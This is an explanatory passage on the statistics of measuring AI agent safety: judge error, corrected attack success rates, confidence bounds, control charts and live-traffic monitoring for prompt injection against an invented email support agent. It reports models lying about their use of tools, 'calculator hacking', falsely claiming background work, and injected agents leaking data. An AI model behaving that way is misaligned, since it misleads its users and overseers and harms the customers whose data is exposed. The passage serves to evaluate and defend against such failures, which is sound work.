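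Model judges are cheap. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, puts the cost of a call to a strong judge at $0.00156 for about 600 tokens of input, so judging 1,200 short replies would cost less than $2. Agent transcripts are usually longer and cost more to judge. A person who needs two minutes per transcript (an invented figure) would take 40 hours to judge 1,200 of them.

Having several model judges vote may improve accuracy only slightly. *VPI-Bench* (2025) compared model judges with human labels on 100 agent logs. A majority vote matched the human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and 95% on whether it had completed it, while GPT-4o alone scored 97% and 95%. Judges can also differ widely in strictness. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that its panel rejected between a quarter and five-sixths of first-pass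 successes in most campaigns, and that individual judges called between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same attempts harmful.

### How often model judges are wrong

Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 600 replies from four models. The judge agreed with the labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed a third of the successes in biology but only 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. The labellers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 replies from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so Timm and colleagues couldn't measure how often the judge misses successful jailbreaks on the most robust models.

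The human labels contained mistakes too. Reviewers who had seen neither verdict relabelled the 84 replies on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed. They overturned the first labeller's verdict in 18 cases.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. It compared four safety judges with human labels, using 6,642 labelled replies from four open models. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label, so taking a vote among them would not have helped.

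Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they chose replies. In the second study, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The second study also used older judges. Both results can be true, since a judge can be right about nearly all of a run's 1,200 attempts even if it is wrong about most of the few it flags.

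### How judge error changes the measured rate

Let a be the true attack success rate (ASR) per attempt. The judge's detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of real successes that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of failed attempts that it flags. Real successes add TPR·a to the measured rate, and failed attempts add FPR·(1 − a). The expected measured rate m is therefore

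m = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 1%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 2%. Then m is 0.90% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. In a run of 1,200 attempts, the judge would flag about 11 of the 12 real successes and about 24 of the 1,188 failures. It would classify about 98% of all attempts correctly, but more than two thirds of the successes it reported would be false.

When the true rate is low, false alarms outnumber detected successes because the judge has many failed attempts to misclassify. With this judge, that happens below a true rate of about 2.2%. If no attack succeeded, the measured ASR would still be 2%. If the true rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate would only fall from 2.9% to 2.1%.

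Missed successes matter more when the true attack success rate is high. With the error rates that Timm and colleagues found, a true rate of 1% would appear as 3.0%, and a true rate of 50% would appear as 39%.

Counting by goals makes false alarms worse. If false alarms occur independently, 10 failed attempts at a goal still have an 18% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.98^10). An agent that resisted every attack on all 120 goals would appear to have failed on about 22 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested and the lowest after correction for false alarms.

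Suppose the provider updates the judge model, and its FPR falls from 2% to 0.5%. The measured ASR becomes 0.90% + 0.495%, or about 1.4%. The team would see its ASR halve and might credit a new filter, although the agent hasn't changed.

### Correcting the rate, and when that fails

Solving the formula for a gives

a = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) recovers the true rate of 1%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

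The correction requires TPR to be higher than FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If they are equal, the judge flags failures at the same rate as successes and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, a small error in either one produces a large error in the result.

When the true rate is low, the correction can fail even with a good judge, because the team has to know FPR very precisely. If FPR were 1% in the example, a measured 2.88% would correspond to a true rate of 2.1%. If it were 3%, the corrected rate would be negative, which is impossible. Uncertainty of this size is normal. Timm and colleagues' estimate of 2.3% comes from eight false alarms among 354 failures, and their range for the true figure is 1.1% to 4.4%.

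The team would need nearly 4,000 human-labelled failures to keep this source of error within half a percentage point, according to Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty. That is more than three times the number of attempts in the whole run. It is much easier to have a person read every attempt the judge flags, about 35 in the example. This review removes nearly all the false alarms and leaves 11 confirmed successes. Dividing by the TPR of 90% then gives an estimate of 12. The team still has to estimate the TPR, but an error of a few percentage points barely changes the answer.

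**Reused error rates.** A correction based on a judge's error rates on one system may mislead when applied to another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true ASR of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this from a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A biology comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The judges in this study marked exam answers, but a team that reuses last year's error rates on a new agent takes the same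 risk.

### Keeping results comparable when the judge changes

The first precaution is to pin the judge by using a dated version of the model and keeping its instructions and thresholds fixed. The provider can still change or withdraw the model, so the team also needs a way to detect a change.

In Li's method, the current judge rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. The items and labels stay the same, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels shifts by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. Li tested this on ratings of ordinary answers and summaries. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system being judged. A common alternative, which repeats a standard statistical test whenever a new score arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of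 the runs in which nothing had changed.

The mail-order company could keep, say, 200 labelled transcripts for this purpose, half of them successful attacks. It would have to collect the successes from many earlier runs, since 200 transcripts picked at random would contain only about two if 1% of attacks succeeded.

A newer judge isn't necessarily stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the old one. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it wrote a different and specific justification for each, so reading only the justifications would not have revealed the problem. The same model could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls, on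 the kind of material it will score, before it replaces the old one.

The fixed transcripts show whether the judge has changed, but not how well it handles a new agent's replies. For each new version of the agent and each type of attack, people should therefore label every new attempt the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the judge's verdicts. When real successes are rare, that sample will contain few or none that the judge missed, so the team should also plant some known successes to estimate TPR.

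An automated attacker needs a different judge from the one that produces the final score. If it improves its attacks using the final judge's verdicts, it may learn to fool the judge instead of the agent.

When the judge changes, the team should use the new one to rescore stored transcripts from earlier runs. Suppose the measured ASR was 2.9% in May under the old judge and 1.4% in June under the new one. If the May transcripts also come out at about 1.4% under the new judge, the apparent improvement came from the change of judge, and the team has no evidence that the agent got safer.

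## Telling a real change from chance

Even with a perfect judge, the number of successful attacks would vary from run to run, because a model can answer the same email differently each time. Before a team reacts to a change, it needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. The simplest case is a run in which no attack succeeded.

### What zero successes can rule out

Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

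upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For the invented company's clean March run of 1,200 attempts, the bound is 0.25%. If 500 attacks a month reach the agent, as the company guessed, slightly more than one a month would still get through at a rate of 0.25%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and warns against calling an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Surgeons should instead consider the whole range of possible risk, from zero to the bound.

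In July 2026, Anthropic reported a browser test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, with its strongest safeguards on. The upper bound on the success rate per scenario is 2.3%, so an attacker with ten attempts might still succeed in about one in 43 scenarios of this kind. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23%, but that figure is valid only if another attempt at the same scenario is as informative as an attempt at a new one. The results without safeguards suggest that it isn't, so 2.3% is the safer figure to quote. In those results, with the model's reasoning on, about 48 attempts succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard, the successes would have been spread over about 40.

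In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval publicly challenged people to email an AI agent running on Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Again assuming independent attempts, this puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%, much lower than the previous bound.

The attempts clearly weren't independent. After the first 4,000 emails, Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that one person had sent 20 variations in four minutes, and that most people had tried a single message without building on the reply. By about the 500th email, the agent had noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, and it began skipping emails that looked like attacks. A support agent that receives one malicious email among hundreds of ordinary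 ones doesn't have that volume to warn it.

Willison sees the result as a sign that developers' training has made injections much harder. He still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. His caution is reasonable, given how often attacks on the same model succeeded in the tests that VentureBeat reported.

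A confidence bound on an attack success rate (ASR) applies only to attacks like those in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate for a whole population of attacks, much as a drug trial estimates survival for a population of patients. The bound accounts for chance in which attacks were sampled, but not for a sample that leaves out the attacks that matter.

### Comparing two runs

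Suppose that successes against the invented agent rise from 14 in September to 31 in October, out of 1,200 attempts each time. The ASR per attempt has more than doubled, from 1.17% to 2.58%. The standard test first treats all the attempts as independent:

1. Pool the runs. Together they have 45 successes in 2,400 attempts, or 1.875%, which is the best estimate of the rate if nothing has changed.
2. Calculate the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. It is √(0.01875 × 0.98125 × (1/1,200 + 1/1,200)), or 0.55 percentage points.
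3. Divide the observed difference, 1.42 points, by the standard error. The result, called z, is about 2.6.
4. Convert z to a p-value, the probability that an unchanged agent would produce a difference at least this large in either direction. Here it is about 0.01.

Most researchers call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one would qualify. But the ten attempts at each goal aren't independent. If one email gets the agent to reveal an address, another email with the same goal is more likely than average to do so too. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster.

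Suppose the correlation between attempts at the same goal is 0.2. With m attempts per goal and a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 1,200 attempts therefore contain only as much information as 429 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or 1.67, to 0.93 points. The difference is still 1.42 points, but z falls to 1.5 and the p-value rises to about 0.13. An unchanged agent would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison out of eight.

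The correlation in real tests can be higher than the assumed 0.2. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, it would be about 0.35 even if the 48 successes had been spread as evenly as possible across the 11 scenarios. In its computer-use test, all 15 or so successes against Opus 5 with reasoning on were in one of the 14 scenarios. That test included 2,800 attempts, but the effective sample size for judging how Opus 5 would do in new scenarios is closer to 14.

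Standard errors on ordinary benchmarks can also be too small when they ignore clusters of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models both ways. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error that allowed for clusters was three times the one that ignored them. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages, it was nearly twice as large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

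### Why it helps to use the same goals

The clustered calculation treats the goals in each run as a separate draw, as if the team had written 120 new goals for October. With new goals, October might look worse because its goals happened to be easier for the attacker. If both runs use the same goals, a difference in goals can't explain the result, and the team can compare each goal's results across the two runs.

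Miller gives the standard error of such a paired comparison. If S and O are the clustered standard errors for September and October, and r is the correlation between the goals' success rates in the two months, then

paired standard error = √(S² + O² − 2rSO)

The more consistently the same goals are easy in both months, the more of the noise cancels. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 raises z from 1.5 to 2.1 and lowers the p-value to about 0.04. A correlation of 0.7 brings z back to about 2.6. The team has to calculate the correlation from its own results. It should decide on the paired analysis before seeing those results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever p-value it likes.

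These formulas become unreliable when only a few goals have any successes. Resampling, which Kaplan uses, is more direct and needs no estimate of either correlation. A program draws a sample of 120 goals at random from the original 120, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 attempts for each one. It calculates the difference between the months, then repeats this with new samples, 10,000 times in all. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If most of October's extra successes came from two goals, many samples will miss one or both of them, and the interval will be wide.

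A team can also check its method by comparing an agent with itself. Kaplan asked each of 40 versions of two small open models the same questions twice. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference between runs excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the 5% expected by chance. If the support team runs its frozen set twice on the same agent and often finds "significant" differences, something is wrong with its statistics or its test conditions. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers, so the team should spread its repeats over several days.

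### How many attempts a run needs

The number of attempts depends on the change that the team wants to be able to detect. Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size, and 80% is the usual target. For a rise from p₁ to p₂, tested at the 5% level with 80% power, each run needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent attempts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last column of this table assumes ten attempts per goal, a correlation of 0.2 and new goals in each run.

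| Rise in ASR per attempt | Independent attempts per run | Clustered attempts per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,320 | 6,480 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 | 10,700 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 3,190 |
| 2% to 10% | 130 | 380 |

With 1,200 clustered attempts and new goals each month, the company could reliably detect a rise in ASR from 1.2% only if it reached about 4.3%. It would usually miss a doubling. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates this calculation and can use simulation when results aren't independent.

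More attempts at the same goals help only up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. After that, most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions. In the support agent's case, 120 new goals can never provide more information than 600 independent attempts, however many times the team tries each goal. The team would do better to write more goals, or to keep the same ones and pair the results.

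Small tests can miss serious changes. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points in how often a model refused. One model refused 87% of the requests before fine-tuning and 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. An 8-point drop would be serious in a real product, but the test was too small to distinguish it from chance.

### Testing every month

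A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. About half of these alarms would be apparent improvements, but the chance of at least one false report of a decline is still 26%.

Tracking more metrics produces more false alarms. If the company tests nine metrics every month, it should expect about five a year. People will probably find an explanation for each one, since something has usually changed that month.

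One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are many tests. *evalci* offers two standard corrections. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of nine with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The library applies either correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. Both corrections make real changes harder to detect, so a team should apply them to metrics that prompt an investigation and treat the rest as background information.

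These corrections suit a batch of metrics from one run better than a series that continues for years. Factories have long monitored such series with charts that have fixed alarm rules. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the same approach applies to language models. With any alarm rule, a lower threshold detects a real change sooner but produces more false alarms.

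### Control charts and CUSUM charts

A control chart compares each new result with the normal variation of an unchanged system. The support team could build one for its frozen set as follows.

1. Run the set repeatedly on the same agent to find the average number of successes and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies. Suppose these are 14 and 4. Ten repeats would cost €2,400 at the invented price, and would still leave the standard deviation uncertain by about a quarter.
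2. Set the upper limit three standard deviations above the average, at 14 + 3 × 4 = 26.
3. Plot each month's number of successes, and investigate if it exceeds 26.

The lower limit would be 2, so a month with one success or none would suggest an improvement. October's 31 successes are above the upper limit, so the team should investigate.

That conclusion depends on using the same attacks every month. If the goals changed each month, their varying difficulty would raise the standard deviation to about 6.2 and the limit to about 33, so 31 would be within the limit. A chart of the fresh set is even harder to interpret because the attacker also improves.

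According to NIST's statistics handbook, a control chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm at any given point with probability 0.0027 when the results follow a normal distribution. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to control charts, gives this as one false alarm every 370 points on average. A chart with one point a month would therefore average more than 30 years between false alarms, compared with 20 months for a monthly test at the 5% level.

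The normal distribution is a poor approximation when successes are rare. A textbook from eCampusOntario requires at least five expected successes per sample. The nightly set of 60 attacks would have fewer than one expected success if the ASR is 1.2%, so the team should calculate the limit from exact probabilities. If the attempts are independent, four or more successes would occur by chance about twice a year and five or more about once in three and a half years, so five is a sensible limit for waking somebody up.

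A control chart is poor at detecting slow drift because it judges each month separately. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from the average over time. The quality-control version of the formula, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives it, is

new total = max(0, old total + new result − target − allowance)

The target is the normal average. The allowance is a small amount subtracted each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides (Bourazas, 2026), recommends an allowance of half the shift that the chart should detect. To detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, which is 4 here, the team would use an allowance of 2. Each month, it subtracts 16 (the target of 14 plus the allowance) from the number of successes, adds the result to the running total, and resets the total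 to zero if it is negative. A common alarm limit is four standard deviations, which is also 16 here.

| Month (invented) | Successes | Successes − 16 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 17 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | +4 | 7 |
| 5 | 19 | +3 | 10 |
| 6 | 21 | +5 | 15 |
| 7 | 22 | +6 | 21 |

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm in month 7, when the total passes 16. After an alarm, the total restarts from zero. The control chart never raises one, because no month comes near its limit of 26. A team that compared each month only with the one before would also miss the drift, since the largest monthly rise is three successes.

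The CUSUM chart is therefore the better choice for slow drift. If the average rose from 14 to 18 and stayed there, the CUSUM chart would take about 8 months to raise an alarm and the control chart about 44, assuming independent, normally distributed results. The CUSUM chart raises false alarms somewhat more often, about once every 340 months. The *XCHART Statement* documentation for SAS, a statistics package, recommends CUSUM charts for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations.

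The control chart can catch a sudden jump sooner than the CUSUM chart. If successes went straight from 14 to 31, the control chart would raise an alarm at once, while the CUSUM total would reach only 15 in the first month, just below its limit. The two charts use the same data, so the team may as well keep both.

The target has to stay fixed while the charts are running. If the team recalculates it each month from recent results, the target will move with any slow decline, making the decline harder to detect. The team can also set a lower threshold that prompts a second run without counting as an alarm. For instance, it could run the frozen set again, for another €240, if there are more than 22 successes. It should decide in advance to judge the two runs together, or it may repeat the test until the result looks better.

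### Showing that quality has not fallen

A team that releases a new version usually wants to show that quality has stayed about the same. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test would almost never find a significant one.

Suppose the old version of the agent completes 460 of 500 ordinary requests (92%) and the new version completes 455 of another 500 (91%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but its standard error is 1.8 points, so the new version could plausibly be almost 4 points worse.

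A non-inferiority test asks whether the team can rule out a decline larger than a set margin. If the company can accept a loss of up to 3 points, the test works like this:

1. Calculate the difference, new minus old, which is −1.0 points.
2. Subtract 1.645 standard errors to get the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. This gives −3.9 points. (A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, and only the lower side matters here.)
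3. Accept the new version only if the lower end is above −3.

The new version fails, although it might be acceptable. With 2,000 requests for each version and the same completion rates, the lower end of the interval would be −2.5 points and the new version would pass. If both versions really complete 92% of requests, the company needs about 1,010 requests for each to have an 80% chance of passing. Giving both versions the same requests and pairing the results would reduce that number.

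The company should set the margin before the test, based on what a decline would cost. At the volume and cost assumed for the stricter mail filter, one extra percentage point of wrongful refusals costs €4,000 a month. If the company isn't willing to pay that, it needs a margin below one point and a much larger test.

Small losses can also add up. Ten updates that each lose 2 points would leave the agent 20 points worse, even if each passed a test with a 3-point margin. The team should therefore also compare each new version with one fixed older version. If the provider has withdrawn that older version, the team should use its stored results on the same requests.

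A passing result applies only to the settings the team tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked questions that tested whether it would seek more resources or autonomy than its task needed. With reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points below that of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The 95% interval ran from 3.2 points worse to 1.4 points better, so the model would have passed a test with a 5-point margin. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse. A company that switches off reasoning to save money needs to repeat the test with it off.

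### When one success is enough

Suppose the agent has withstood 1,200 attempts every month, and then one email gets it to send out every customer's address. One success in 1,200 raises the upper 95% bound on the attack success rate only from 0.25% to about 0.4%. No significance test would detect a change, and neither chart would raise an alarm.

The company should still act the same day. A significance test checks whether the success rate has risen, but it is more urgent to know whether an email can make the agent leak the list at all. Once somebody has read the transcript and confirmed the leak, the company knows that one can, and further attempts would show only how often the attack works.

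An attack that rarely works can still do great damage because it takes almost no effort to repeat. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target. An email that works once in a thousand attempts will probably work at least once if a fraudster sends it to several thousand shops that use similar agents.

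The company should therefore set its alert thresholds by severity. For unauthorised refunds of up to €100, it can wait for a chart to raise an alarm, since the likely loss is small and a false alarm wastes people's time. For personal data, a single confirmed leak should trigger an alert.

Statistics become useful again once the company has a fix to test. If the email worked in 10% of attempts before the fix, five failed attempts in a row afterwards are weak evidence that the fix works, because that would happen 59% of the time without it. It takes 29 consecutive failures to bring that probability below 5%.

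## Measuring safety in live traffic

A red team may never think of the email that gets the support agent to send out every customer's address. In that case, the company will first see it in real mail. Live traffic also contains uses that nobody planned for, and it is the only place where the company can count actual losses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring in use and adversarial audits as separate methods, each with its own blind spots.

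### What real use reveals

Some of the most detailed published figures come from ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Model judges looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour in real conversations | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
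|---|---|---|
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a red team would probably not have thought to test for it in advance.

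Live rates can also move in the opposite direction from test results. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of these prompts that produced forbidden sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate in real conversations rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 16 of 27 such comparisons, slightly better than chance. One likely reason is that these prompts test whether a developer has fixed old failures, while the live rate depends on everything people ask and how often they ask it.

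Users' reactions can reveal failures that no judge was looking for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for clarification or suggesting a backup. The code looked reasonable until the user ran it and reported that all the data had gone.

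### What each signal counts

The mail-order company can't read every email, so it has to rely on signals that something may be wrong.

| Signal | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter triggers | Messages that resemble known attacks, including honest ones | Attacks that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Blocked tool actions | Actions that broke a fixed limit | Harmful actions within the limit, such as an undeserved €40 refund |
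| Unusual sequences of actions | Cases that differ from the agent's normal pattern | Attacks that look like ordinary work |
| User reports | Harm that somebody noticed and took the trouble to report | Harm that the victim can't see or blames on something else |
| Confirmed incidents | Cases that an employee investigated and found to be real | Everything that nobody investigated |

A blocked action is more serious than a filter trigger, because the agent has already tried to do something it shouldn't. But the €100 limit also blocks legitimate payments, such as a refund for a €150 lamp, so the company should count payments that an employee rejects separately from those the employee approves.

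A sequence of actions can be a problem even when each step is acceptable by itself. The agent looks up a customer's address many times a day, but 50 lookups while answering one email would be alarming. OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after broadly similar incidents, and rebuilt its monitoring to assess whole sequences of actions.

In its security guidance for AI applications, Microsoft recommends recording rejected inputs and flagged outputs, though the customer-service chatbot in its example logs all inputs and outputs. A company that keeps only the flagged messages can't check its logs for what its filter missed.

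### Why a traffic figure isn't an attack success rate

Suppose 500 attacks reach the support agent in a month and 10 succeed, so the true attack success rate (ASR) is 2% per attempt. The company's monitoring detects 400 of the 490 failures but only 2 of the 10 successes, since an attack that succeeds against the agent often evades detection too. The company would report 2 successes in 402 known attacks, or 0.5%. That rate omits the 98 undetected attacks, 8 of which succeeded.

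Now suppose the company improves its monitoring and detects 8 of the successes and 440 of the failures (all these figures are invented). The reported rate more than triples to 8 in 448, or 1.8%, although neither the attackers nor the agent has changed. A manager who sees only that rate might punish the team for improving its monitoring.

The reported success rate can also be too high. If the company learned of attacks only from its accountants, who trace bad refunds, every attack it knew about would have succeeded, and the reported rate would be 100%.

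### Why blocked attempts rise

Suppose the mail filter blocks 300 emails in May and 600 in June, out of 100,000 each month. The increase could come from more attacks, a stricter filter, or a change in legitimate email, such as a new courier whose delivery notices resemble injections.

The company can separate these explanations by running both months' stored emails through both versions of the filter, without sending anything to the agent:

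| Emails blocked (invented) | May filter | June filter |
|---|---|---|
| May emails | 300 | 540 |
| June emails | 330 | 600 |

The June filter blocks 80% more of May's emails than the May filter does, so the stricter filter explains most of the rise. The May filter blocks only 30 more emails in June than in May. An employee then reads the 630 emails that the May filter blocked across both months. If she finds 180 attacks in May and 182 in June, only 2 of the 30 extra blocks were attacks, and the other 28 were emails from honest customers. She should count senders as well as emails, because one persistent fraudster can send 200 emails.

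A similar check works for the agent's own behaviour. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes grouping requests by meaning and comparing the distribution of responses within each group over time. One measure of the difference is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose the agent paid 70% of broken-lamp claims in May, asked for a photo in 20% and refused 10%. In June, the figures were 60%, 20% and 20%. The total variation is (10 + 0 + 10) / 2, or 10 percentage points. A rise in the number of lamp claims wouldn't affect it, provided the claims stayed similar. The comparison can use the previous month or a fixed starting point. As with a CUSUM chart, the fixed starting point is better for detecting slow drift.

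Misbehaviour rates in live traffic can vary considerably even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI edited its system prompts during those periods, so chance and changes in users don't explain all of the variation. A company that compares the week before an update with the week after can easily misidentify the cause of a change.

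### When attacks are rare

In another example with invented figures, a larger shop receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate requests.

- True alerts: 100 × 90% = 90
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.1% = about 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 90 / 1,090 = about 8%

The detector classifies 99.9% of requests correctly, yet eleven out of twelve alerts are false. A judge's false alarms cause the same problem in a red-team run, but the problem is worse in live traffic because attacks are much rarer there.

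Catching every attack would add only 10 true alerts. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts, and almost half of the remaining alerts would be real. The total number of alerts is also a poor measure of how many attacks there are. If attacks doubled from 100 to 200, alerts would rise from 1,090 to 1,180. If attacks stayed at 100 but the rate of wrongful flags rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, alerts would rise to about 1,190. The shop should therefore chart confirmed attacks separately from alerts.

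Some false alerts have causes that are easy to remove. *Nautilus Compass*, a tool that watches agents for changes in behaviour, at first raised alerts about automated messages from the software around the agent, such as reminders and notices of finished tasks. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) estimates that skipping those messages cut false alerts by 80% in the developers' own sessions.

**Checking in stages.** A fast first check can scan everything and pass its alerts to a slower, more thorough one. If the second check keeps 81 of the 90 true alerts and only 50 of the 1,000 false ones, people have to read 131 alerts, 62% of which are real, but the shop misses nine more attacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated stages that run on the company's internal traffic before people respond: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model,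 an investigating agent and an automated investigation.

Probes suit the first stage because they take little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that separate classifiers for inputs and outputs are now standard around leading models, but that classifiers that read text can add a lot of delay and computation. A company that rents a model usually can't install its own probes because it has no access to the model's internal activity. It would have to use a small text classifier instead.

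Good benchmark scores are not enough to show that a detector is ready for live traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which tests monitors that watch agents for misuse, warns against treating its scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real traffic.

### Sampling what nobody flagged

The shop can find out how many alerts are false by reading them, but the alerts don't include the 10 attacks that the detector missed. To estimate the number of missed attacks, people also have to read a random sample of unflagged requests.

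A random sample is good for measuring common problems but nearly useless for finding rare attacks. If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of honest requests, 1,000 randomly chosen emails will contain about 20 such cases. But if the detector missed 10 attacks among 998,910 unflagged requests, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing even one. Finding none would only show, by the rule of three, that the detector had probably missed fewer than 3,000.

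Stratified sampling gives a better estimate by drawing more of the sample from traffic where problems are likely. Suppose the detector gives every request a risk score, and 8 of the 10 missed attacks are among the 10,000 requests that came closest to being flagged. If employees read a random quarter of those, they will find about two attacks, each representing four, for an estimate of eight in that group. They also read 500 of the other 988,910 requests and will almost certainly find no attacks. Because that result is consistent with up to about 5,900 missed attacks in the low-risk group, the shop should report the estimate of eight for the high-risk group only.

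Models can read far more than people can. At Li's price of $0.00156 for judging a short text, a model could read all 100,000 of the mail-order company's monthly emails for about $160, though someone would again need to check its false alarms. LASER, which OpenAI introduced on its *Alignment Research Blog*, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

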